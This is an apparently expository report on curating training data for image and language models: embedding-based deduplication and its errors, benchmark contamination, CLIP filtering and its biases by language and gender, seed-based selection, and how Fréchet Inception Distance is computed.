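The largest text example comes from the Chinese company Meituan. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of two trillion tokens of English web text. MinHash reduced the filtered pages from about 23.3 billion to 7.97 billion, and deduplication by embedding then removed another 19 percent of those, or about 1.5 billion pages. Models trained on data that skipped the embedding step did worse on benchmarks.

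### Different facts in similar sentences

At this scale, nobody can read everything the method deletes, and some of the deleted items will not be copies. *CREDENCE* gives an example in which a similarity threshold of 0.80 merged two claims about the same person, "born in 1921" and "reigned from 1927". Both can be true, for instance of a child king, and neither implies the other.

For example, suppose an encoder described each claim with three numbers, one for the person, one for birth and one for reign. The claim about the year of birth might get the embedding (2, 1, 0) and the claim about the start of the reign (2, 0, 1). Their dot product is 4 and both have length √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.80. All of that similarity comes from the shared subject. A method that groups the two claims and keeps one item per group would delete either the year of birth or the start of the reign.

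A threshold of 0.85 would keep both texts in this pair, but it would also keep more real repetitions. As the previous section showed, rewording a sentence often moves its embedding more than changing a number in it does. So there may be no threshold that merges "born in 1921" with a free paraphrase of it but keeps it separate from "born in 1927".

The same problem affects whole pages. Tirumala and colleagues print samples from a cluster that they consider driven by duplication, and all the samples describe villages in India. One page says that Seenti, in Rajasthan, has 186 people in "Main Work", and another gives 3,523 for Kodunaickenpatty pudur, in Tamil Nadu. The wording is otherwise nearly the same. A language model learns little about English from the thousandth such page, but the page may be its only source of information about that village. Li and colleagues also count pages that calculate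 tax rates for different jurisdictions as duplicates, calling them "semantically equivalent", although a taxpayer needs the rate for the right jurisdiction.

### How often a high similarity is wrong

Li and colleagues, unusually, tried to count the mistakes. They collected pairs of pages with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, in steps of 0.01, had OpenAI's GPT-4o label them, and compared four encoders. Jina-v3 gave too much weight to how pages began, and its false positive rate was above 40 percent even at high similarities. Two sizes of the Qwen3 encoder were worse overall at telling duplicates from other pairs. The team chose embeddinggemma-300m, whose scores followed the labels most closely.

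Even the chosen encoder made many mistakes. The table shows its false positive rates in percent, first when a single match is enough to delete a page and then with a voting rule that Li and colleagues designed. They do not define "false positive rate", but it appears to mean the share of supposed duplicates that GPT-4o did not label as duplicates.

| Cosine similarity | Single match | With voting |
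|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 37.5 | 28.03 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 34.8 | 21.89 |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 42.2 | 23.13 |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 54.5 | 29.70 |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 65.8 | 35.49 |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 71.6 | 34.45 |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 85.0 | 44.37 |

On this reading, more than a third of the pairs with nearly identical embeddings were not duplicates. At a similarity of about 0.95, a common threshold, the method would be wrong about half the time.

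These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and Li and colleagues report no human check of its labels. It is unclear what GPT-4o counted as a duplicate. If it labeled tax pages for different places as duplicates, as the team would, a stricter reader would find even more wrong deletions. If it treated pages as distinct whenever a number changed, the team would have been glad to remove many of the "false positives".

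The rates also apply only to this encoder, since thresholds do not carry over from one encoder to another. One reason is that CLIP's training does not fix what a similarity of 0.9 means on its own. The loss depends only on how far the right caption's similarity exceeds those of the wrong ones, so scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give the same loss as 0.5 and 0.2. CLIP also learns a scaling factor that stretches or shrinks these gaps. Many text encoders learn in a similar way, and anisotropy pushes the similarities of some of them towards 1.

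Abbas and colleagues removed half of LAION-440M at a CLIP similarity threshold of 0.876 and lost little accuracy. With embeddinggemma, 85 percent of the matches were already wrong in the table's lowest band, which is above 0.876.

The voting rule deletes a page as redundant once its matches total at least 10 points. Each match adds between 2 points, for a similarity of 0.90 to 0.92, and 8 points, for a similarity above 0.99. Two close matches or five weak ones are therefore enough to delete a page. If two near-copies have no other matches, each gets at most 8 points, so voting alone would keep both.

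With voting, the rates fell in every band, from 37.5 to 28.03 percent in the highest. Li and colleagues argue that voting helps because several independent errors are unlikely to coincide, but the errors are hardly independent, since all the scores come from one encoder. A page about one village may resemble thousands of pages about other villages, and each of those pages adds points for the same wrong reason.

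The rule was meant to protect technical pages, which tend to have similar embeddings because they share specialist vocabulary. It probably did not succeed. Pages on science, technology and mathematics made up 25.11 percent of the collection before this step and 19.49 percent after it. If these shares hold for the whole collection, the step removed about 37 percent of the technical pages and only 13 percent of the others. Technical pages may, however, contain more real repetition, such as unit converters. Later steps raised the technical share to 33.58 percent, mostly by filtering out pages with little informative content, but did not restore the deleted technical pages.

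### Effects on gender, skin tone and age

Deduplication can also change which people appear in a dataset. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained three CLIP models to measure this effect. One used all of LAION-400M (by then about 375 million images, since some links had stopped working), one used the half that SemDeDup kept, and one used a half chosen by a modified method. On six standard measures of image recognition and search, the models trained on half the data scored at most 0.8 points below the model trained on all of it.

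They then tested the models on FACET, a set of photographs in which reviewers had labelled people's occupations and other roles, along with their apparent gender, skin tone and age. For each of 52 roles, they compared the share of people the model recognised in each group. A gap of 0.1 could mean that the model recognised 80 percent of masculine-looking nurses and 70 percent of feminine-looking ones, or the reverse. The table gives the average gap across roles and the largest gap for any role.

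| Groups compared | Gap | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | Average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| | Worst | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| | Worst | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| | Worst | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
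| | Worst | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.153 |

SemDeDup made both gender gaps larger. For skin tone, the average gap grew but the worst gap shrank slightly. All four gaps across the two age comparisons became a little smaller.

Results were also mixed in a second test, on a set of faces called FairFace. Slyman and colleagues used the models to search the faces for phrases like "a photo of a smart person", and checked whether each group appeared among the top 1,000 results as often as in the whole set. The favoured gender was overrepresented by about 13 percent on average with the full training data, and by about 17 percent after SemDeDup. For both race and age, overrepresentation of the most favoured group fell slightly, while underrepresentation of the least favoured group got worse.

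The fix, FairDeDup, changes only which image is kept from each group of duplicates. Slyman and colleagues wrote short captions for 110 combinations of attributes such as age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity, and embedded the captions with CLIP's text encoder. As FairDeDup goes through a cluster, it tracks how well the images kept so far match each caption. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the caption with the weakest matches so far. It does this separately for every cluster, because otherwise it could make up for a shortage of women among doctors by keeping more women among nurses.

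FairDeDup had smaller gaps than SemDeDup in every row of the table except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people, where it was worse than both alternatives. On FairFace, it brought the gender imbalance back to about 13 percent, but it overrepresented the most favoured age group more than the full data did (34 percent against 27 percent). Slyman and colleagues appear to have trained only one model per dataset, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

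They also used FACET's labelled images to track what the two methods kept. Before deduplication, 32.92 percent of the people were outside the majority gender category. SemDeDup reduced this to 31.91 percent and FairDeDup to 32.29 percent. The shifts are small, but they went in the same direction for skin tone and age.

FairDeDup's fix depends on the same encoder that made the selection necessary. If CLIP links a description to a stereotype, FairDeDup will keep the images that fit the stereotype. If k-means puts male and female dancers into separate clusters, it can do little to balance them.

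These results still favour deduplication for general-purpose models. It can halve the cost of training with almost no loss in average accuracy, and it makes a model less likely to memorise pictures or passages that occur thousands of times. The losses fall on particular subjects and groups, so a developer who looks only at the average will not see them. Some of these losses are easy to reduce. Abbas and colleagues found that the choice of which copy to keep made almost no difference to ImageNet accuracy, so developers can choose copies that correct an imbalance. FairDeDup's selection step took about an hour on a machine with 32 processors. Recovering a fact that appeared only on a deleted page is harder.

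### Copies of test questions in the training data

Developers also compare embeddings across datasets to check whether their training data contain questions from the benchmarks they use for testing. Deleting a training example that only resembles a test question does little harm, but missing a copy of a test question can inflate the model's score.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is all public. They used an encoder that ranked second on a well-known leaderboard to embed one percent of the model's main training data and all of its fine-tuning data. For each test question, they took the 0.1 percent of training items with the highest cosine similarity and had Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash judge whether items in a sample of them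 were semantic duplicates, meaning that learning to solve the item would be enough to solve the test question. For example, one question in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that did the same thing with different code.

The share of real duplicates rose steeply with similarity, from close to zero at the lower end of the sample to between 60 and 85 percent above a similarity of 0.8. High similarity is therefore good evidence of duplication, but if a filter deleted everything above 0.8, 15 to 40 percent of its deletions would be wrong, and it would miss every duplicate below that threshold.

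Checking only the closest match misses even more duplicates. For CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, the closest training item was a duplicate for 28.4 percent of the problems. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked the 100 closest items in each training dataset, they found at least one duplicate for 75.9 percent of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. They estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, which would be about 800 in a set of two million.

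The usual checks catch very few of these. Spiesberger and colleagues applied the published methods of several AI developers, most of which look for shared strings of text, to the duplicates they had confirmed. Together, the methods removed 10.87 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57 percent of the MBPP duplicates. One method used embeddings from UniXcoder, an encoder for program code, with a similarity threshold of 0.8, and caught only 0.20 percent of the MBPP duplicates. By contrast, most pairs that scored above 0.8 with the encoder used for the search were duplicates.

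The search must also have missed some duplicates, because the judge only received items that the encoder had ranked near the top, and a duplicate with an unusual embedding would have ranked lower. In a comparison with human labels, the judge also missed 30.4 percent of the cases in which a CodeForces problem was part of a larger training task, but it accepted at most 5.5 percent of the pairs that people had rejected.

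However, the definition of a duplicate is broad, so some of what Spiesberger and colleagues count as contamination may be ordinary learning. Flattening a list, for example, is a basic skill that a programming model should see in training. When they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the MBPP questions, its score on a different programming benchmark, HumanEval, rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent.

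The effect was easier to isolate on MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries, because the search had found no duplicates of it in Olmo's data. Spiesberger and colleagues wrote new stories around the logical structure of half the mysteries and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them. Its accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent, even on the half they had not rewritten. Its score on another set of detective puzzles barely changed, though it was already close to guessing on those. In a more realistic test, with 4 duplicates of each mystery per 10,000 training examples, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data.

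They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training items with the highest cosine similarity to the mysteries, none of which were duplicates. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 65.3 or 68.6 percent depending on which dataset the items came from. On a benchmark of logic puzzles, training on the most similar items lowered the score from 36.9 to 22.9 percent. Shared solutions inflate scores, but embeddings mostly reflect shared subject matter and wording. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend using embeddings only to find candidate duplicates. They suggest that developers then identify the actual duplicates with a small, openly available model trained for the task, instead of the similarity threshold they use now.

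## Choosing training data by embedding score

Deduplication compares training items with one another. CLIP filtering instead scores each image-caption pair on its own, and it usually discards far more data.

### How CLIP filtering works

Most captions in web datasets are alt-text, the words a web page supplies for blind users' screen readers and in case an image doesn't display. But many site owners write alt-text for search engines or fill it with words like "blank", so developers need a way to find the captions that describe their images.

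The method became popular through LAION, a community project that publishes open datasets. For *LAION-400M* (2021), Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues took image addresses and alt-texts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped texts under five characters, image files under five kilobytes, and repeated pairs. They then embedded each remaining image and its text with OpenAI's CLIP and kept pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, a threshold they had chosen by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained.

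For a larger collection, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English captions. The English part of the dataset, called LAION-2B-en or LAION-2B, has 2.32 billion pairs. For other languages they used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. The filter removed about 90 percent of 50 billion images.

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a competition in choosing training data. Participants select image-text pairs from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion, and train a CLIP model on them with a fixed procedure and computing budget. The model's score on 38 tasks measures the quality of the selection. Among the CLIP filters Gadre and colleagues tried, the best kept the 30 percent of pairs whose image and text embeddings were most similar. The similarity threshold for this 30 percent depends on the encoder. Hong,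 Kohno and colleagues note in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) that it is 0.281 with the small CLIP model that LAION used and 0.243 with a larger one.

The table gives DataComp's results at the largest scale, in percent. Every model trained on 12.8 billion examples in total, so the smaller datasets were repeated several times. The ImageNet column again gives accuracy without training on ImageNet's labels. The retrieval column covers finding the right image for a text, finding the right text for an image, and a word-association task.

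| Selection | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | All 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION-2B's rules | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Top 30 percent by CLIP | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Top 30 percent, and similar to ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

With a pool and budget a tenth as large, the top-30-percent filter produced a much bigger gain, raising ImageNet accuracy from 45.9 to 57.8 percent. At that scale, however, simple rules about language, caption length and image size gave better retrieval scores than the CLIP filter (48.0 against 46.6).

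The gains from CLIP filtering are far too large to be chance. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) describes training at least ten models on each of several selections from a pool of 128 million pairs. Between runs on the same selection, the average score over the 38 tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. A half-point difference between two single runs therefore means little, but CLIP filtering improved the average by about three points at the largest scale and seven at the 128-million scale.

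### Which pairs the filter removes

A rising average can hide large differences in what the filter keeps, as it did for deduplication. Hong and colleagues audited the top-30-percent filter on a 12.8-million-pair sample of CommonPool by calculating pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

CommonPool has no labels for the people in its pictures, so the researchers had to infer which groups they belonged to. They searched captions for words such as "lesbian" or "Muslim". They ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and used its guesses of gender and age for the roughly 11,000 images with exactly one face. As a second method, they compared the CLIP embeddings of these faces with those of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. They used software to identify the language of 100,000 captions, and took web addresses and server locations as rough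 evidence of the country.

Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities had lower pass rates than captions with other identity words. Pages from Western countries generally passed more often than pages from elsewhere. English had the highest pass rate of any common language, at 48 percent, compared with 30 percent for the whole pool.

A group's share after filtering is its old share multiplied by its pass rate and divided by the overall pass rate. English captions made up 35.5 percent of the sample. Out of 1,000 pairs, then, 355 are English and about 170 of them pass. The filter keeps 300 pairs in all, so only 130 of the 645 others pass, a rate of 20 percent. The English share rises from 35.5 percent to

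35.5 × 0.48 / 0.30 = 56.8 percent

and English goes from a minority of the data to a majority.

Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that are already underrepresented in the raw data also have lower pass rates, so filtering reduces their share further. The pattern also appeared for gender. The face-analysis software labelled 42.1 percent more single-face images male than female before filtering and 63.9 percent more afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41 to 38 percent. Women had the higher pass rate among young people, but men had the higher rate among older people.

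Race did not follow the pattern. Faces that the embedding method matched to white people made up 66.8 percent of the images, but they passed at a lower rate than faces matched to Black or Latino people. Faces matched to Asian people had the lowest pass rate.

These differences in outcome don't establish that CLIP treats equally good captions differently. Sites about one group may have better alt-text than sites about another. The language gap has a more direct explanation, which is that OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so it can't reliably score how well captions in other languages fit their images. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and other countries shrank, and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. The inferred labels are also unreliable, especially for race. The changed proportions still matter to anyone training a model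 on the filtered data, whatever caused them.

The highest pass rates belonged to stock-photo sites, whose business depends on accurate captions. Many of these pictures require a licence.

A CLIP score also doesn't measure whether a picture should be in a dataset. About a quarter of the pairs from sites classified as pornographic, violent or extremist passed the CLIP filter, slightly below the average for the pool, although an earlier filter was supposed to have removed explicit material. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after the researcher David Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it.

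### Text printed inside images

A picture of a book cover shows the book's title, and the caption often repeats it. CLIP can match the picture to the caption by reading the title, whatever else the picture shows. For a developer who wants a model to recognise objects, this means CLIP is sensitive to something irrelevant.

For *T-MARS* (2023), Maini, Goyal and colleagues inspected 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand. In 46.7 percent, the picture matched the caption and contained no text. In 19.1 percent, both the picture and its printed text matched the caption, as when a wine bottle labelled "vintage" had the caption "vintage wine". In 20.7 percent, only the printed text matched. The remaining pictures had unrelated text, such as a website's name, or did not fit their captions at all.

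*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* extends the count to nearly two billion pairs from LAION-2B using text-recognition software. Of the images, 54.6 percent contained text, and about 61 percent of those had captions that repeated at least one of the words exactly. Most of the top five percent of pairs by CLIP score contained such images.

The researchers then tested whether the text was responsible for the scores. They used software to paint over it, filling the gap from the surrounding pixels, and recomputed each image's similarity to its unchanged caption. Removing the text lowered the average score from 0.336 to 0.297. As a control, they painted over the places where other images had text, which lowered the average only to 0.326. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture. Pairs needed a score of 0.28 to enter LAION-2B, so a good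 many probably got in because of their printed text. Some images, however, scored higher after their text was removed.

*T-MARS* turns the same operation into a filter. It finds the text in each image, covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, computes the CLIP similarity between the covered image and the caption, and keeps the highest-scoring half of the pairs. Training then uses the original, uncovered images. The method only has to locate text, which takes about a tenth of the computation needed to read it.

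Maini and colleagues trained a model on 64 million LAION pairs, and it recognised 26.3 percent of ImageNet pictures. Tightening the CLIP threshold to keep only the half with the highest ordinary scores lowered accuracy to 25.7 percent. Keeping the half that scored highest after masking raised it to 32.5 percent. On DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, a model trained on data selected with masking reached 33.0 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for the standard CLIP filter.

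They also measured how each kind of picture affects accuracy by adding pairs of one kind at a time to a set of 180,000 good picture-caption pairs. Pictures that matched their captions only through printed text reduced accuracy about as much as wrongly captioned pictures did. Pictures with useful visual content raised accuracy by similar amounts with or without text, which is a reason not to delete every picture that contains text.

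The masked score still misclassifies many pairs. Maini and colleagues sorted 500 pairs by hand. *T-MARS* removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text in the image matched the caption, but also 50 of the 96 in which both the text and the picture matched, and 76 of the 234 ordinary pictures without text.

Masking would be the wrong choice for an image generator that has to draw posters or shop signs.

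### When CLIP chooses the data for the next CLIP

OpenAI never released CLIP's training pairs, so people who wanted to reproduce the model trained on LAION. Because LAION was filtered using CLIP, the original model influenced its successors.

The first models trained on data filtered with OpenAI's model were slightly less accurate than that model. Gadre and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and the same number of training examples. ImageNet accuracy was 75.5 percent with OpenAI's data, 72.8 percent with LAION-400M, and 73.1 percent with LAION-2B, even though LAION-2B has almost six times as many pairs as OpenAI's set. But a model can be more accurate than the one that selected its data. A model trained on the top 30 percent of CommonPool, selected with OpenAI's model, reached 76.4 percent.

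Sensitivity to printed text appears to have grown. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* describes rendering common words on blank backgrounds and measuring how similar each picture was to its word. OpenCLIP, the copy trained on LAION-2B, showed a stronger bias towards text than OpenAI's CLIP. Filtering may not be the only cause, because OpenAI also collected its pairs differently. It searched for about 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The Parrot Captions team found more direct evidence by training CLIP models on selected parts of LAION. Models trained on captions that repeated the printed text became good at spotting text and lost most of their ability to recognise anything else.

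A more accurate CLIP model does not necessarily choose better training data, so using each new CLIP to choose data for the next may not keep improving accuracy. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) filtered the same 128 million pairs with many different CLIP models and trained a new model on each result. The filters' ImageNet accuracy did not correlate with that of the models trained on their selections. One filter chose data as well as OpenAI's CLIP did, even though its ImageNet accuracy was 30 percent lower.

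The filter's usefulness depended on how clean its own training data was. Fang and colleagues began with ten million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a relatively clean public dataset, and gradually replaced them with unfiltered web pairs. The filter's ImageNet accuracy declined steadily as the share of web pairs grew, but its usefulness as a filter dropped as soon as they added a small share. With more web pairs, its selections were hardly better than no filtering. This may be because training on mismatched pairs teaches an encoder to give such pairs high similarities, which hurts a filter more than a classifier.

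They then built a model specifically for filtering. They started from OpenAI's weights, trained the model on 357 million image-caption pairs with captions that people had verified, and finished by training it on the training sets of ImageNet and two collections of carefully captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30k. The 15 percent of CommonPool that the filter scored highest became the dataset DFN-2B. A model trained on DFN-2B recognised 81.4 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 79.2 percent for a model trained on the best selection in *DataComp*, but its average over the 38 tasks was only 0.6 points higher (66.9 against 66.3).

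The filter's final training step helps explain the difference. On a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, this step raised the ImageNet accuracy of models trained on the data the filter selected by 5.4 points, but raised their 38-task average by one point. The filter had learned from ImageNet's training pictures and favoured web pictures like them, so ImageNet accuracy was a less independent test of data quality.

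Training the filter takes less than a fiftieth of the compute needed to train the final CLIP model. Clean training data is harder to get, but the filter doesn't need an enormous amount. Filtering the 128-million pool with a model trained only on Conceptual 12M gave slightly better ImageNet accuracy than filtering it with OpenAI's CLIP (28.9 percent against 27.3).

Cleaner data may not remove CLIP's blind spots. The DFN model in the earlier table of visual differences comes from this line of work, and it was still poor at detecting differences in orientation.

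### English captions and benchmark scores

Many developers discard non-English captions before computing any CLIP scores, and the practice persists because it improves the scores that most papers report. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models at Google on three versions of the company's web data. One had only English captions, one had captions in all languages, and one had all captions translated into English. Each model saw ten billion pairs, and the team trained three models per version to measure chance variation. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

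| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding an image's caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household items in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Everyday objects in six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |

Training on English-only data produced higher scores than training on translated data on the two standard benchmarks, whose photographs come mostly from Western countries, and lower scores on the other three. All five differences were statistically significant. In one example, the English-only model misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto.

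The loss was largest for poor households. On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 62.4 percent of the items in the richest homes and 29.9 percent in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. Translated global data reduced the gap to 27.4 points.

The team's remedy is to train on the global data first and on English captions at the end. A model that spent the last sixth of its training on English captions reached 70.3 percent on ImageNet, matching the English-only model to within chance variation. It recognised 45.9 percent of the landmarks, about two points more than the English-only model, but lost most of the gain from training on translated data alone, which reached 49.5 percent. Mixing the data from the start, with five English-only examples for each global one, gave a slightly better landmark score (46.4 percent) and the same ImageNet accuracy, but it requires training a new model.

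Pouget and colleagues also added a similarity filter trained on global data, which removed about 60 percent of the pairs. The main results did not change, so using a filter that works in other languages does not make up for discarding data in those languages beforehand.

Another remedy is to change the filter's input. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) translated the captions of DataComp's 128 million pairs into English, then filtered the pairs with a public version of the network by Fang and colleagues. The table compares the best selection of each kind, again in percent. The GeoDE column shows accuracy for the region where it is lowest.

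| Training data | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | All 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, English captions only | 28.3 | 66.6 | 32.7 |
| Filtered with original captions | 31.6 | 68.8 | 35.0 |
| The same pairs, translated after filtering | 30.4 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| Filtered after translation | 32.9 | 70.9 | 35.9 |
| Second and fourth rows combined | 33.6 | 72.5 | 36.1 |

Translation alone made the data worse, as the third row shows. Alt-text is often ungrammatical or mixes languages, and the translation model added errors. The benefit came from the filter choosing different images. English captions make up about a third of the raw pool but most of the highest-scoring pairs. After translation, most of the highest-scoring pairs were originally in other languages, and about a third of the selected images were new.

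The 0.9-point gain on the 38 tasks between the second and fourth rows is only about twice the variation expected by chance between two single runs. The result from combining both versions is more reliable, because with ten times as much training the combination beat the original captions by 4.2 points on ImageNet and 2.1 points on average.

English-only data gave the best ImageNet score in one project and the worst in the other, most likely because the projects had different amounts of English data. Nguyen and colleagues had only 16 million pairs in their English-only selection, so they had to train on each one eight times, while Google had far more English pairs. If this explanation is right, discarding other languages helps on Western benchmarks only for developers who have plenty of English data.

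Both remedies have drawbacks that the benchmarks do not fully measure. A translation model has to process every caption, and a literal translation can lose what made the original informative. A developer who serves users in many languages also needs a text encoder trained on those languages. In Google's experiments, the model trained on untranslated captions was the best at matching images with non-English text.

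### Selecting by resemblance to a trusted dataset

A CLIP score requires a caption, but developers can also select pictures by how much they resemble those in a smaller, trusted dataset, often called a seed dataset.

The last row of the DataComp table uses this method. Gadre and colleagues took English pairs with captions of reasonable length and sorted their CLIP image embeddings into 100,000 clusters. They then found the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training image and kept only the pairs in those clusters. Adding this filter to the CLIP score raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4 to 79.2 percent and the average over all tasks from 65.0 to 66.3.

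As with DFN-2B, the larger gain was on the benchmark that had guided the selection. The selected data also takes on the seed dataset's geography along with its subjects. Earlier work cited by Nguyen and colleagues found that 53 percent of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and Great Britain. A photograph of a kind of stove that is common in Nigeria but absent from ImageNet may fall into a cluster that no ImageNet picture matches, and so be excluded however good the photograph and its caption are.

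Meta used retrieval to build the training data for DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder. Oquab and colleagues started with about 1.2 billion web images and removed near-copies. They took seed images from ImageNet, its larger parent collection ImageNet-22k, a set of landmark photographs, and several specialised datasets. They then embedded all the images with a network trained on ImageNet-22k. For large seed datasets, they retrieved a few nearest neighbours of each seed image, and for small ones they sampled from the clusters that the seed images fell into. This produced a training set of 142 million images. Although DINOv2 was trained without labels, the categories people had chosen for the seed datasets influenced which images it was trained on.

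For DINOv3, Meta began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and relied less on seed datasets. It clustered the images' DINOv2 embeddings at several levels, from fine to coarse, and sampled evenly across the clusters. If 900 of 1,000 pictures show dogs and 100 show stoves, sampling 50 from each cluster gives both subjects the same weight. The sampling produced about 1.7 billion images, the largest part of the training data. Meta added images retrieved with seed datasets, as it had for DINOv2, and some public datasets, including ImageNet itself.

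Sampling evenly across clusters removes the preference for common subjects, but it makes the selection depend more on which images the encoder groups together as one subject. If DINOv2 gives two kinds of stove nearly the same embedding, they share one cluster's quota, and the rarer kind may hardly appear. This is also another loop, because one generation of an encoder is used to select the training data for the next. This loop doesn't use captions, so it avoids CLIP's tendency to match captions to words printed in the image.

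### What developers use now

CLIP filtering remains in use, usually as one step among several. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* lists the usual cleaning steps for image-caption data as removing very short texts and damaged or tiny images, selecting by language, deduplicating, and removing malicious content. It adds that most people who reproduce or extend CLIP still rely on open datasets, most often LAION's. Those who use LAION's data are using images filtered with the small CLIP model available when LAION began collecting, so their data reflects that model's bias toward images with printed text.

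Developers of image generators have moved to other encoders, such as the multilingual and Chinese versions of CLIP mentioned at the start of this report. Hong and colleagues measured pass rates for one OpenAI model at one threshold, and the rates may be quite different for filters that use these other encoders. Checking would take little work, since the scores already exist and a sample of 100,000 captions was enough to reveal the language gap.

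## How Fréchet Inception Distance is computed and what it misses

Filtering and deduplication score items singly or in pairs, while the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) for generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading image generators. The usual score until then, the Inception Score, used only the generated images. It was high when Inception-v3 classified each image confidently and the images together covered many classes, whether or not they resembled the training data.

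### From images to one number

The calculation starts by embedding both collections with Inception-v3. Heusel and colleagues used the whole training set as the real collection and generated 50,000 images to compare with it. This is still common practice. *Back to Basics* (2026), for example, describes generating 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and comparing them with the ImageNet training set.

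The next step reduces each collection to a mean and a covariance matrix. The mean, μ, is a list of 2,048 averages, one for each entry of the embedding. The covariance matrix, Σ, is a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Its diagonal holds each entry's variance (the square of its standard deviation), and every other cell records how strongly two entries rise and fall together. With subscript 1 for the real images and 2 for the generated ones, the formula is

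FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the two means. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The exponent 1/2 stands for a matrix square root, which gives Σ₁Σ₂ when multiplied by itself. FID is zero when both the means and the covariances match.

If the embedding had only one number, each covariance matrix would be a single variance, σ², and the formula would become

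FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂ = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

If real images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated images have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance is (3 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2.

When an embedding has two or more entries, FID also depends on the correlations between them. Suppose an embedding has two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both collections. The entries have a correlation of 0.96 in the real images and are uncorrelated in the generated images. The real embeddings then have a standard deviation of 1.4 along one diagonal and 0.2 along the other, while the generated ones have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. FID is (1.4 − 1)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 0.8, even though each entry's mean and variance are the same in both collections.

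The formula gives the exact squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, the bell-shaped distributions that a mean and a covariance describe completely. This is the smallest average squared distance that points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons". They assumed a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it assumes the least beyond those two facts. Real embeddings are not Gaussian. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) point out in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that the entries in Inception-v3 embeddings are never negative and about 2 percent of them are typically exactly zero. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) therefore calls FID a convenient Gaussian proxy for a Wasserstein-type distance.

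To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged a set of celebrity photographs in six ways: two kinds of noise, blur, black rectangles, a swirl effect, and replacing some photographs with ImageNet pictures. FID rose with every increase in damage, while the Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way. But these defects are crude, and a developer choosing between two good generators needs to measure much smaller differences.

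A misleading FID can come from the encoder, from the reduction to a mean and a covariance, or from chance in sampling and training.

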